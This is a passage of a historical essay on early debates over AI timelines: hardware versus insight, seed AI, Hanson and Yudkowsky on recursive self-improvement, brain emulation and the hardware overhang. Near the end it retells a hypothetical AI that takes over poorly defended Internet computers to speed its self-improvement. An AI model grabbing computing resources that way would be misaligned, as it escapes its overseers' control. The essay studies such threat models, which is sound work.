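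Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to stall until it understood what its own parts do and how they fit together. Until then, it could speed up its existing parts but not design new ones. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. It had produced original results in game-playing and circuit design, but it could not program itself to work in new domains. If he was right, faster hardware would let a program like EURISKO search more widely, but it would still stall.

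But he also thought that raw power might affect the outcome as much as the complexities of architecture. He thought a superintelligence might be able to write a program for a Mac Plus, a home computer of the 1980s, that would bring about the Singularity, but that it was improbable any human could. In *Human AI to superhuman*, posted to the list on 7 September 1998, he made two guesses about how much computing power AI would need. A crude imitation of the brain, by people who did not know how the brain wires itself, might need a hundred times the brain's computing power and still run extremely slowly. If human programmers turned out to be more efficient than the brain's wiring process, a tenth of the brain's power might be enough.

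Yudkowsky's two guesses differ by a factor of a thousand, or 15 years of progress if computing power doubles every 18 months. Bostrom's two bounds are equally far apart because he was unsure how much a brain computes. Yudkowsky was instead unsure how good the programmers would be, and more neuroscience of the kind that Moravec and Bostrom relied on would not have settled that.

His two cases also lead to different futures. The program that needs a hundred times the brain's power starts out inefficient, but once it becomes as efficient as a brain, its old abilities take up only 1% of its machine and it can use the other 99% to go further. The program that needs only a tenth of the brain's power has no such spare capacity, and might stay at the human level through two or three more doublings of hardware. Yudkowsky thought this pause could last ten years at most. That estimate relied on a hardware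 trend itself, since the pause would end when the machines got faster.

Yudkowsky also thought that computing power could produce real improvements in ability. He cited the chess machine Deep Thought, which he said played qualitatively better chess by doing an enormous amount of simple search. McCarthy took the same kind of success as a sign that programmers did not understand how people play chess. Both could be right, because a method designed with little understanding can still work if the machine is fast enough. Yudkowsky later based his argument about danger on that possibility.

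A February 1999 message on the list, *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, estimates when hardware will be powerful enough to run a seed AI. A single supercomputer would be powerful enough in 2020 at the earliest, and a Beowulf cluster, a set of ordinary computers wired together, by 2010. A much larger network, using a substantial part of the Internet, could run one immediately, "if we had the software". The message adds that linking the machines would probably take far less programming than the AI itself. Forecasts for a single supercomputer or cluster therefore settle little about when there will be enough hardware, if many more machines can be used at once.

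Yudkowsky also worried about hardware. In June 1999, he wrote in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (Yudkowsky 1999) that designing an AI was not enough, and that he also had to make sure there would be an Internet able to run it. He thought at the time that the hardware industry was in serious jeopardy.

### A plan that kept getting cheaper

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out how to build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these deadlines because he thought weapons based on nanotechnology, meaning machinery built atom by atom, could destroy humanity, and he wanted an AI to exist before they did. Most of the plan was about software, though one task was to secure hardware able to run the finished program, probably by renting supercomputers.

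He first spelled out in this document that AI is not "a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Adding a large store of facts would not be enough either. He thought a mind was so complex that no single project with realistic funding could write one. He therefore proposed to publish the core design as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, and to make it so useful to programmers that an industry would grow around it and do most of the development.

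Yudkowsky also had an explanation for why earlier researchers had believed in simple principles. They had founded the field between the 1950s and the 1970s, with small teams and computers far weaker than a modern pocket calculator, so they had preferred theories of the mind that promised success with such limited means. This explanation is fairly close to Moravec's view. If weak computers led researchers to adopt bad theories, then AI lacked good ideas partly because it had lacked good hardware, and faster machines would help by making more ambitious theories worth considering. Moravec had made a similar point about aeroplanes and engines. But in Yudkowsky's version, researchers must also drop the old theories, and a faster computer does not make them do so.

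In a note added after he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky called much of the plan obsolete. He thought that, with a better understanding of seed AI, a private research team might be able to build one, and he kept the worldwide industry as a fallback. In about two years, his estimate of the effort required had gone from a Manhattan Project to a worldwide industry and then to a small team. Hardware had improved by one or two doublings in that time, which explains little of the change. His estimate changed mainly because his idea of how to build the AI did. This fits his view that knowledge determines how much else a project needs. It also shows how unstable such estimates are when the only measure of knowledge is the forecaster's own sense of progress.

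### Physics envy

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper for an anthology on general AI, Yudkowsky (2002) gave his fullest diagnosis of why AI had failed. He called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and compared a mind to a body. The heart's specialised job is to supply the other organs with oxygen, and without it the whole body stops working. He argued that a mind also consists of subsystems that depend on one another, so a design that leaves out an essential one will produce no mind at all rather than a weaker one.

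Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years looking for a single process that would explain all of intelligence. He called this "physics envy", because they hoped to match physicists, who had found a few equations that underlie many different phenomena. Researchers announced in turn that the secret was logic, parallel processing, or randomness, and each time they expected everything else about the mind to follow. He thought physics was a bad model because physicists look for an unknown bottom layer, while AI researchers already know theirs, which is ones and zeroes. The difficulty is in arranging them, just as knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms does not tell anyone how to build one.

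He thought the habit had also stopped researchers from building on each other's work. He again cited EURISKO, whose self-modifying rules had given unprecedented results and then almost disappeared from the field. Even Lenat's next project, the fact-collecting program CYC, apparently did not use them. Other researchers, he argued, had treated EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have kept it as a useful tool. But he admitted there was a more mundane explanation. Lenat had not released the source code, and the design was too complicated for anyone to rebuild in an afternoon. The methods that spread, such as neural networks and search trees, were ones a programmer could set up alone and use at once.

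Yudkowsky based his claim that intelligence needs many principles on evolutionary psychology, especially the work of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued that evolution has no particular tendency to build organisms on simple, general principles. He added an argument from genetics. If an eye needs five independent genes and each is present in only 20% of the population, the chance of inheriting all five is 0.2^5, or one in 3,125. A complicated organ can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all of its parts. On this argument, all humans share the machinery of intelligence, and the differences between a genius and anyone else are small variations on top of it. AI researchers had to reproduce what separates a human from an amoeba, and people cannot observe most of that by introspection.

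Bostrom had drawn nearly the opposite lesson four years earlier, when he took the uniformity of the cortex as a sign that a few learning rules might explain most of it. Yudkowsky pointed to the 52 anatomically distinct areas in each half of the cortex. Both descriptions are accurate, but the areas could differ either because evolution specified each of them or because one learning process received different inputs. The experiments on rewired ferrets favour Bostrom on this point, though they are weaker evidence about the rest of the brain.

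Yudkowsky criticized neural networks in the paper. Early enthusiasts had claimed that they shared the parallel architecture of the human brain. He replied that the enthusiasts should at most have claimed the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong. He did call the networks "generically intelligent", because people can train them on any problem that can be solved in steps gradual enough for the available computing power. He meant this as faint praise, since a method can be applicable to any kind of problem without amounting to a general mind. But by his own description, what a neural network can learn depends on computing power, and he did not ask how much more one could learn on much faster machines.

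Yudkowsky thought it was feasible to build a mind this complicated because engineers need not follow the order of events in evolution, though he warned that AI is always harder than it looks, even to someone who has allowed for that. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it accumulated a great deal of complicated machinery for other purposes before it happened to produce general intelligence. Engineers can design several parts to work together from the start. They can begin with a seed AI, a complete but very stupid mind, and use whatever intelligence it has to help build the rest. His optimism rested on this approach. If the smallest mind that can usefully help with its own design is already very complicated, starting with one saves little work, and he had no estimate of how complicated it would have to be.

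### Why faster computers worried him

By the mid-2000s, Yudkowsky's main concern had moved from how to build an AI to how to build a safe one. Yudkowsky (2006) circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Its short section on hardware discusses the common belief that large computers are what makes AI possible, which he found extremely questionable. He thought futurists wrote about hardware because they could measure it, while progress in understanding intelligence was reported less because nobody could graph it. This explains why forecasters would favour hardware even if it did not matter much, but it is not evidence that hardware doesn't matter.

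Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, and the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning among other things, is about six times as large. Those are modest differences in hardware, yet humans went to the Moon. He took this to suggest that software matters more than hardware, and that a small increase in hardware can support a large improvement in software. The comparison cannot really separate their effects, because brain size and organisation changed together over millions of years and nobody knows what either change would have done alone.

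He also imagined a company whose promising prototype attracts $100 million, enough to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the prototype anything like a thousand times as intelligent, but he added that doubt alone was unreliable when no one could do the calculation.

Yudkowsky thought hardware could partly replace understanding, and he saw this as a danger. With faster machines, people could build AI by brute force, or by combining techniques that work for reasons they do not understand, but neither approach would help them make the AI Friendly. He could accept failure at both AI and Friendly AI, or success at both, but not success at AI alone, which he thought Moore's law made easier every year.

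In the early sections of the draft, Yudkowsky pictured researchers who pile up working algorithms until the whole system becomes intelligent, much as natural selection accumulates mutations, without understanding how it works. They might then believe that it would be friendly, with no better reason than they had for their other beliefs about it. He compared the early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, because some early researchers could no more say why a layered network trained by backpropagation should be intelligent than alchemists could say why a sequence of reagents should turn lead into gold.

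Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army, though he could not find a first-hand source for it and thought it might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had kept out of the training. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A faster computer would have shortened the training but not corrected this error.

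Computing power therefore worried him even when it was a by-product of something else. If a well-meaning international consortium developed nanotechnology and prevented all the obvious accidents, one of its first products would be extremely powerful small computers, since they are easy to make and look safe. Someone could then use them to produce an unfriendly AI by brute force.

His attitude to controls on supercomputers was consistent with this. He would not campaign for them, because he doubted their benefit and expected the whole AI community to resist. But he would not put much effort into opposing them either, because he did not expect the people building a safe AI to need supercomputers. Computers were already everywhere, which he compared to cars and ships having run on enriched uranium before anyone thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

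The chapter narrows the claim that insight is missing to a claim about safe AI. Enough computing power can make up for a lack of insight when people build an AI, but not when they build a safe one. Someone who expected AI to come from brute force could therefore agree with nearly everything Yudkowsky wrote about danger, and would only add that brute force was the more likely route to AI.

### Three claims about hardware and ideas

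These texts suggest three claims that are easy to confuse because each counts against simple hardware forecasts. The first is that the computing power AGI needs depends on what people know. The second is that the brain is inefficient, so AGI could run on less computing power than a brain. The third is that a few deep insights would be enough to build AGI. Someone can believe any one of these without the other two, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

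The hardware requirement almost certainly depends on knowledge, as the compute-centric writers' own figures show. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second assumes that programmers know what each piece of brain tissue achieves. Programmers who don't know would have to simulate the biology, which would take up to a million times as much computing power. But this alone does not make insight the bottleneck. If knowledge grew at a steady and measurable rate, a forecaster could extrapolate the fall in the hardware requirement along with the growth in computing power. The insight-centric view also requires knowledge to arrive unpredictably, which Yudkowsky supported with historical analogies. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear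 reaction. The example shows that an expert can be wrong about what is missing, but not how often that happens, and Yudkowsky picked it because it is dramatic.

Physics gives good support to the claim that the brain is inefficient, but only in the speed and energy use of each operation. In his chapter, Yudkowsky writes that signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at 150 metres per second, a two-millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse uses about 15,000 attojoules of energy, five million times the theoretical minimum of 0.003 attojoules for one irreversible bit operation at room temperature. He concluded that one could in principle build a brain that thinks a million times as fast, with no increase in size or temperature. But such a machine may still have to perform as many operations as the brain does, and Bostrom's and Moravec's forecasts depended on that number.

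Whether AGI could manage with fewer operations than the brain depends on its algorithms, and Yudkowsky had only general reasons to think it could. He thought that evolution often finds good designs but rarely the best ones. In 1998 he had also pointed out that an AI could have a built-in sense for computer code, much as people have one for shapes and distances, and would write programs far more easily than humans do. But he had also allowed that a first attempt might need a hundred times the brain's power. McCarthy went much further when he said that the machines of the 1970s were fast enough. If Moravec's comparison was right, McCarthy's claim implies that a good program needs about a millionth of a brain's computing power, and he had no program that could show it.

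In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky rejected the claim people most readily associate with him, that a few deep insights would be enough. He said he was biased against the search for a single essence of intelligence, and he warned that even his own idea of a system of subsystems was not the key. A designer would need the right subsystems doing the right things, which would take many discoveries. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* leans a little the other way. He wrote there that programmers building an AI to work out the orbits of the planets would need to know the mathematics of probability but no astronomy. That makes general intelligence sound as if it follows from a compact theory of how to learn from evidence. Salamon and her colleagues at the Institute weakly favoured simple principles in 2010, which put them further still from the 2002 paper.

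The two views can both be right. Probability theory may define what it means to draw the right conclusion from evidence, while a machine with limited time and memory may still need many specialised parts to approximate that standard. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting when AGI will arrive. A small group could find one or two missing ideas with little warning, but if hundreds are missing, progress should be more gradual and partly visible to outsiders, which is roughly what Hanson argued against Yudkowsky. So someone can believe that AI needs new ideas without expecting a lone genius to find them or AGI to arrive suddenly.

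### How many researchers agreed?

By 2010 the Institute had dropped the target dates and the five-year boasts. Yudkowsky and colleagues said only that AI would probably require new insight. They didn't say how much or what kind, so people on either side of the argument about simple principles could agree. They also wrote that most of the AI field regarded software rather than hardware as the bottleneck. They cited no survey, but McCarthy had reported the same about his colleagues three years earlier.

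McCarthy and Yudkowsky both thought that fundamental ideas were missing, but they disagreed about how large that obstacle was, and neither could measure it. McCarthy concluded that nobody could say when AI would arrive, while Yudkowsky, in 1999, set 2010 as his target. Majority opinion among researchers does not settle the matter either because, as Hanson had pointed out to Moravec, many of them had deliberately chosen problems that they thought faster processors would not solve.

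The Institute itself considered hardware relevant. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed several advantages that AI researchers had over their predecessors, as reasons to prepare for the possibility that AI would come within decades. These included better algorithms, larger research budgets, discoveries in neuroscience, enormous datasets, and computers fast enough to run algorithms that had previously needed too much computation.

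## Could general AI come from many small advances or from copying the brain?

Hanson had told Moravec that he relied too heavily on hardware, but he did not think general AI depended on a few great ideas either. In September 1998 he replied on the Extropians list to Yudkowsky, who had described the history of AI as a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". Yudkowsky counted neural networks, the speech-understanding program HEARSAY II, and EURISKO among the wins. He called the pattern "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" and expected a seed AI to follow it, with improvement being either very easy or very hard. He made an exception for fields such as voice recognition, where he agreed with Moravec that hardware set the pace, because he thought the principles were right and progress was slow only because computers were too weak.

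Hanson answered that if most progress came from half a dozen big insights, they would all fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was very far from true, he concluded that experts owe their advantage to many small insights that take years of reading and experience to collect.

Hanson also thought Yudkowsky had missed the lesson of EURISKO. Lenat built EURISKO after his earlier program, AM, stopped making progress. In *EURISKO*, he attributed this to AM's inability to discover new rules of thumb, so he designed EURISKO to improve its own. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It became champion at a war game without having played a human before, but it eventually stopped improving, even though Lenat removed bad rules. According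 to Hanson, Lenat concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge. His next project, CYC, was meant to do this.

Yudkowsky still blamed EURISKO's lack of understanding ten years later. Both explanations fit a program that improves for a while and then stops.

The one-page argument works well for the AI programs of 1998, which did take people years to learn to build. It is weaker for general AI, because nobody had built it and the missing ideas may not resemble the ones already found. A big idea can also be short but hard to use. Newton's laws of motion fit on a page, but understanding them isn't enough to design a bridge.

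The number of missing ideas also affects how well anyone can predict the date. Suppose that researchers need *n* more ideas, find them one at a time at random moments, and take 30 years on average to find them all. The standard deviation of the date, a measure of how far off a forecast is likely to be, is then

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ years}$$

This is 30 years if one idea is missing, about 12 years if six are, and about one year if a thousand are. So if Hanson was right, forecasters might predict AGI from the rate of past progress, without a hardware trend. But they would have to know how many ideas were still missing, and a shortage of money or computers could still delay all of them at once.

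Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on what counted as evidence. Yudkowsky had cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans, as an example of a breakthrough. Hanson replied that such events had raised the rate of growth, but that the number of Cro-Magnons had not multiplied a hundredfold in a few years. He thought history gave some reason to expect faster growth in future, but little reason to expect godlike AIs within weeks. He then suggested ten processes for comparison, including economic growth, scientific progress, and the record of particular learning programs. Yudkowsky accepted none of them. He relied on his own design for a seed AI, which he thought was good enough to refute other people's forecasts but not to prove his own. He also called the argument from Moore's law "specious", unless it came from a researcher who could describe exactly how engineers would reach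 a given level of computing power. When Hanson asked what empirical support the theory could have, Yudkowsky answered that only people with technical knowledge could follow the valid reasons for it.

### The debate of 2008

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in a series of blog posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can undercut most industries. He then described Douglas Engelbart, the person who had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had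 seen a demonstration of modern software, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called "lumpy design", and smaller when competitors can copy each other. He thought the winners in the farming and industrial transitions had smaller leads than those in earlier transitions, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added how quickly a competitor can use its output to produce more. But they disagreed about whether AI design was lumpy and how much an AI's improvements would help it improve further.

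Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, described several ways steady effort can produce a sudden jump in ability. In a cascade, one advance leads to a different one, as when farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into it. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He expected AI programmers who had insights into intelligence to gain sudden advantages over those who didn't.

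His example of a cycle was the nuclear reactor that Fermi's team built in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The important number is *k*, the average number of further splits each split causes. At *k* = 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 in all before the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached *k* = 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

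Yudkowsky suggested asking for the equivalent number in a self-improving AI, which is how many further improvements each improvement leads to. He admitted the comparison was inexact, because a programmer has to invent a new improvement each time and there is no common unit for discoveries. A reader of the post objected that Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium would start the reaction, while Yudkowsky was only warning that surprises happen. The objection was fair, because the reactor shows that a small change can have a huge effect but gives no reason to think an AI would be near such a threshold.

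*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes testing whether a feedback loop is strong by checking whether a one-off gain makes the process run much faster afterwards. For example, a windfall noticeably raises the later earnings of someone who invests half of it, but not of someone who spends it all. Yudkowsky applied this test to the computer industry by imagining Intel's engineers working with computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future. He guessed that Moore's law would mean a doubling every nineteen months with the older computers and every seventeen with the newer ones, instead of every eighteen. If so, faster computers hardly help people to design faster computers. He called Moore's law a "red herring" and did not think anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive.

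A reader replied that engineers could not simulate the newest chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought Intel would link many old machines together, but he had said from the start that he did not work there and could not really answer the question.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's work failed the same test, because better computer tools had not sped up Engelbart's engineering enough to produce the next round of tools. Hanson objected that tools can improve each other in a loop without growth accelerating. He added that if Yudkowsky used "recursion" to mean only loops that do accelerate, nobody yet knew whether a self-improving AI would be one. He also objected that Yudkowsky's equations left out standard parts of even the simplest economic growth models.

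The examples of EURISKO and Engelbart could not settle the matter, since Hanson could treat them as typical and Yudkowsky could say that their self-improvement loops were too weak. It would have been more useful to know whether advances in AI make later ones easier and how long a leading team stays ahead before others copy it, but neither man had a record of either.

### Copying a brain instead of understanding it

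Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was of little use to people who did not know how to program a machine that powerful. Whole brain emulation would avoid the need for most of that knowledge by scanning a particular brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford. They thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, but that nobody could clearly measure how far AI was from success.

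To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into pieces, and image them, probably with electron microscopes. The workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then turn the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing each cell, finding the synapses, and estimating how each part responds to signals. A computer would run the model by updating the state of every part from moment to moment, and would also simulate a body and surroundings. The builders would need to know how each small part changes, but not how the parts together produce thought.

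Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that above some level of detail, the brain's behaviour doesn't depend on the exact course of smaller events. Programmers can ignore the electric currents in a chip for the same reason. Emulation may be infeasible if the brain has no such level, and otherwise the computing power required depends on where the level lies. The table gives their estimates of when a million-dollar machine could run one human brain in real time. The earlier dates are based on computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the later dates on tenfold growth every 6.4 years, as for ordinary computers.

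| What the simulation represents | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| The above, plus chemicals used in metabolism and signalling | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| The above, plus proteins | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
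| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

Most people at the workshop expected that copying the brain would require a level of detail between individual neurons and their chemistry. The computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million across that range, compared with a factor of a thousand between Bostrom's two bounds for the brain in 1998. A billion-dollar project could reach the required computing power 11 to 19 years sooner. The figures are rough. The inputs for individual neurons multiply to 10^19, not the stated 10^18, though Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that a factor of ten shifts the date by only about five years.

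The table quantifies the trade-off between knowledge and computing power. Scientists understand the mechanics of molecules far better than what a region of the brain computes, so simulating the brain at a finer level requires less insight into the mind but vastly more operations.

Faster hardware would help run a brain simulation, but it can't supply the measurements the simulation needs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its nervous system in 1986. In 2008 they still lacked detailed data on the neurons' electrical behaviour, although computers were easily fast enough to simulate so few. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless expected computing power, and funding for large scanning facilities, to be the most likely obstacles to large simulations. They also noted that money can buy more microscopes and computers fairly easily but is less effective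 at filling gaps in neuroscience. The worm example suggests that these gaps could last longer than the shortage of hardware. Emulation avoids the need for a theory of intelligence, which nobody has yet, but requires a great deal of knowledge about cells. People can at least collect that knowledge piece by piece.

### What would emulations do to economic growth?

An emulation would be software, so its owner could copy a skilled worker for the price of another computer. Hanson argued that factories could then produce workers as fast as they produced machines, and that the world economy might double every few weeks or months instead of about every 15 years. He expected the leading project to become very rich but not to take over the world, because it would still have rivals, customers, and suppliers.

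Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, thought emulations could lead to a much more sudden and uneven change than Hanson expected. The first team to succeed could keep its emulations rather than sell them, run many copies of its best researchers, and have them improve the software until the team was far ahead of everyone else. Whether Hanson or Shulman was right depends partly on how soon a second team would succeed and how much spare hardware the first could get.

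Yudkowsky offered a simpler case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which he called not "the tiniest bit realistic". He imagined that everyone, including the chip designers, already ran on the chips that their own factories made. Let *y* be the time that the designers experience and *t* the time on an outside clock. If computing speed grows exponentially with the time that people spend on research, then, in suitable units,

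$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y}, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

and *y* becomes infinite at a finite time *C*, as in his calculation from the 1990s. Again he did not believe in the infinity, but this time he also considered what would happen if progress in hardware stalled for ten years of the designers' time. If they had already gone through eight doublings, they would be thinking 256 times as fast as at the start, and people outside would see a pause of two weeks.

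In this imaginary world, the speed of progress does depend on computing power, which determines how fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky found the scenario uninteresting because the researchers only become faster. He thought better-designed minds would matter far more, noting that a chimpanzee can't do a human's work no matter how many years it has.

### Putting the views into one model

By 2009 the Singularity Institute had built The Uncertain Future, a website where people could enter their views about hardware, brains, and new ideas and see when those views implied AI would arrive. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented it as an alternative to the specific predictions that futurists such as Kurzweil made without attaching probabilities. Visitors drew a probability curve for each question. Two people who disagreed about when AI would arrive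 could then find out which of their answers accounted for the disagreement.

The site treated brain-like AI and AI based on a theory of intelligence as separate routes. *A5 Math*, a page explaining the calculation, gives the probability that someone has built brain-like AI by a given year as a product:

$$P(\text{brain-like}) = P(\text{possible in principle}) \times P(\text{enough hardware}) \times P(\text{enough knowledge of the brain})$$

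The site calculated the hardware term from users' answers about how much computing power a dollar would buy, how much the best-funded project could spend, and how much computing power a brain-like AI would need. Hardware was sufficient once that project could buy more computing power than the AI needed. Users also chose when Moore's law would end, and progress in the model levelled off gradually around that time.

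Users were likely to be unsure of the requirement and the budget by whole powers of ten, so the model used bell curves for the logarithms of these quantities. In such a model, separate uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A user who is unsure of the requirement by three powers of ten and of the budget by one is unsure of their ratio by

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2$$

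powers of ten. Knowing the budget exactly would reduce this only to 3. Someone who wanted a better hardware forecast would therefore do best to find out how much detail an emulation needs.

For the other route, users gave a single curve for the year in which someone would build AI from a theory of intelligence. The site offered ready-made curves based on the remarks of well-known people. The one for McCarthy centred on about 2150, and one of those for Moravec on about 2040. The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* then combines the two routes, subtracting the cases in which both succeed so as not to count them twice:

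$$P(\text{AI}) = P(\text{brain-like}) + P(\text{theory}) - P(\text{brain-like}) \times P(\text{theory})$$

Suppose a user thinks AI is 90% likely to be possible in principle and, for 2040, gives an 80% chance of enough hardware, a 30% chance of enough knowledge of the brain, and a 25% chance of AI from theory. These estimates imply about a 22% chance of brain-like AI and a 41% chance of AI by either route. If the user became certain that there would be enough hardware, the total would rise only to 45%, but certainty that there would be enough knowledge of the brain would raise it to 79%. For someone confident about neuroscience and doubtful about hardware, certainty about hardware would raise the total more. Further questions covered catastrophes that could interrupt research and enhancements to human intelligence that could speed it up.

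The multiplication is correct only if the answers are independent, and The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* concedes that they aren't. If scientists had to copy the brain neuron by neuron rather than coarsely, they would need both more hardware and better scanning. The two routes aren't independent either, because both fail if AI is impossible in principle. People can also be too optimistic about every technology at once, so very early and very late dates are more likely than the model implies.

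The model explicitly includes computing power in its forecast for brain-like AI, but not in its forecast for AI from theory. A user who agreed with Moravec that faster machines help researchers find ideas could express this only by guessing an earlier date.

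## What happens if the hardware arrives before the ideas?

Sandberg expected a faster takeoff if AGI was held up by a lack of ideas than if it was held up by a lack of hardware, because there would be spare computing power by the time someone built it. The Uncertain Future estimated when someone would build AI, but not how large this surplus, called the hardware overhang, would be by then.

### How the idea got its name

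Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, already had most of the idea. He based his dates on hardware trends, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he thought the software would probably be tricky to write and take many false starts. If so, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment". He expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it, since they might only be adjusting the settings of a program that had always been unresponsive.

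Vinge also reported that experts disagreed widely about when hardware would match the brain. At a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if this group was right, hardware progress might level off before machines caught up, and the Singularity might never happen.

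Bostrom guessed in 1998 that software might follow within a few years of adequate hardware, leaving time for only a small surplus of computing power to build up.

Yudkowsky was using the term "hardware overhang" by December 2008, in a blog post called *Hard takeoff*. He didn't define it, so other people may have used it before him. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. The AI then took over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or legally rented a large number. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on 10,000 times as much hardware. He didn't think more hardware would help a badly designed program, and wrote that he would not fear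 CYC even on a computer the size of the Moon.

Yudkowsky also saw an overhang in the speed of individual steps. A processor of 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a difference of about 20 million times. The brain does a great many things at once, but he suspected that most of this parallel activity only compensates for slow neurons. He thought a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than the brain. A reader replied that the brain's parallel processing does useful computation, much as a graphics chip does. If the reader was right, a machine would need about as many operations as Moravec and Bostrom had counted, however fast each one was.

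In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg used the idea to link the date of AGI to the speed of takeoff. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. If AGI comes late, it is probably because it depends on rare inventions that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people do in ten, because researchers must see the result of one experiment before they design the next. Hardware keeps improving while they wait. As evidence, he noted that since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people working in computer science had grown about twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

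Sandberg considered trying to reach whole brain emulation first, since hardware might be what limits it and its takeoff would then be gentler. But he warned that emulation could also have a hardware overhang if gaps in neuroscience delayed it until computers were more than fast enough.

Salamon (2011) listed the speed of software among four reasons to expect a rapid transition after the first human-level AIs, and thought it mattered most if software was the bottleneck. In a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon called the surplus of hardware a "computing overhang". The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang*, which cites the chapter, defines the term more loosely, as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before, so a much better chess program reveals an overhang even if AGI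 is a century away.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) fitted the idea into a general account of takeoff:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the argument, explains that recalcitrance could be very low if researchers find a single last insight when everything else is ready. It could also be low for hardware, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Bostrom thought the same might be true of written knowledge, since a smart AI could quickly read the whole Internet.

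AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the definition that best fits the original worry. There is an overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software.

### A thousand brains for the price of one

Suppose that a million dollars buys enough computing power to run a human-level program, but nobody knows how to write one. Someone works it out 15 years later. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every 18 months, hardware has gone through ten doublings in the meantime, and a million dollars now runs about 1,000 copies. For a delay of *d* years and a doubling time of *h* years,

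$$\text{copies for the price of one} = 2^{d/h}$$

The table applies the formula to the time that different writers allowed for software.

| Delay between hardware and software | Who allowed this long | Copies, doubling every 18 months | Copies, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
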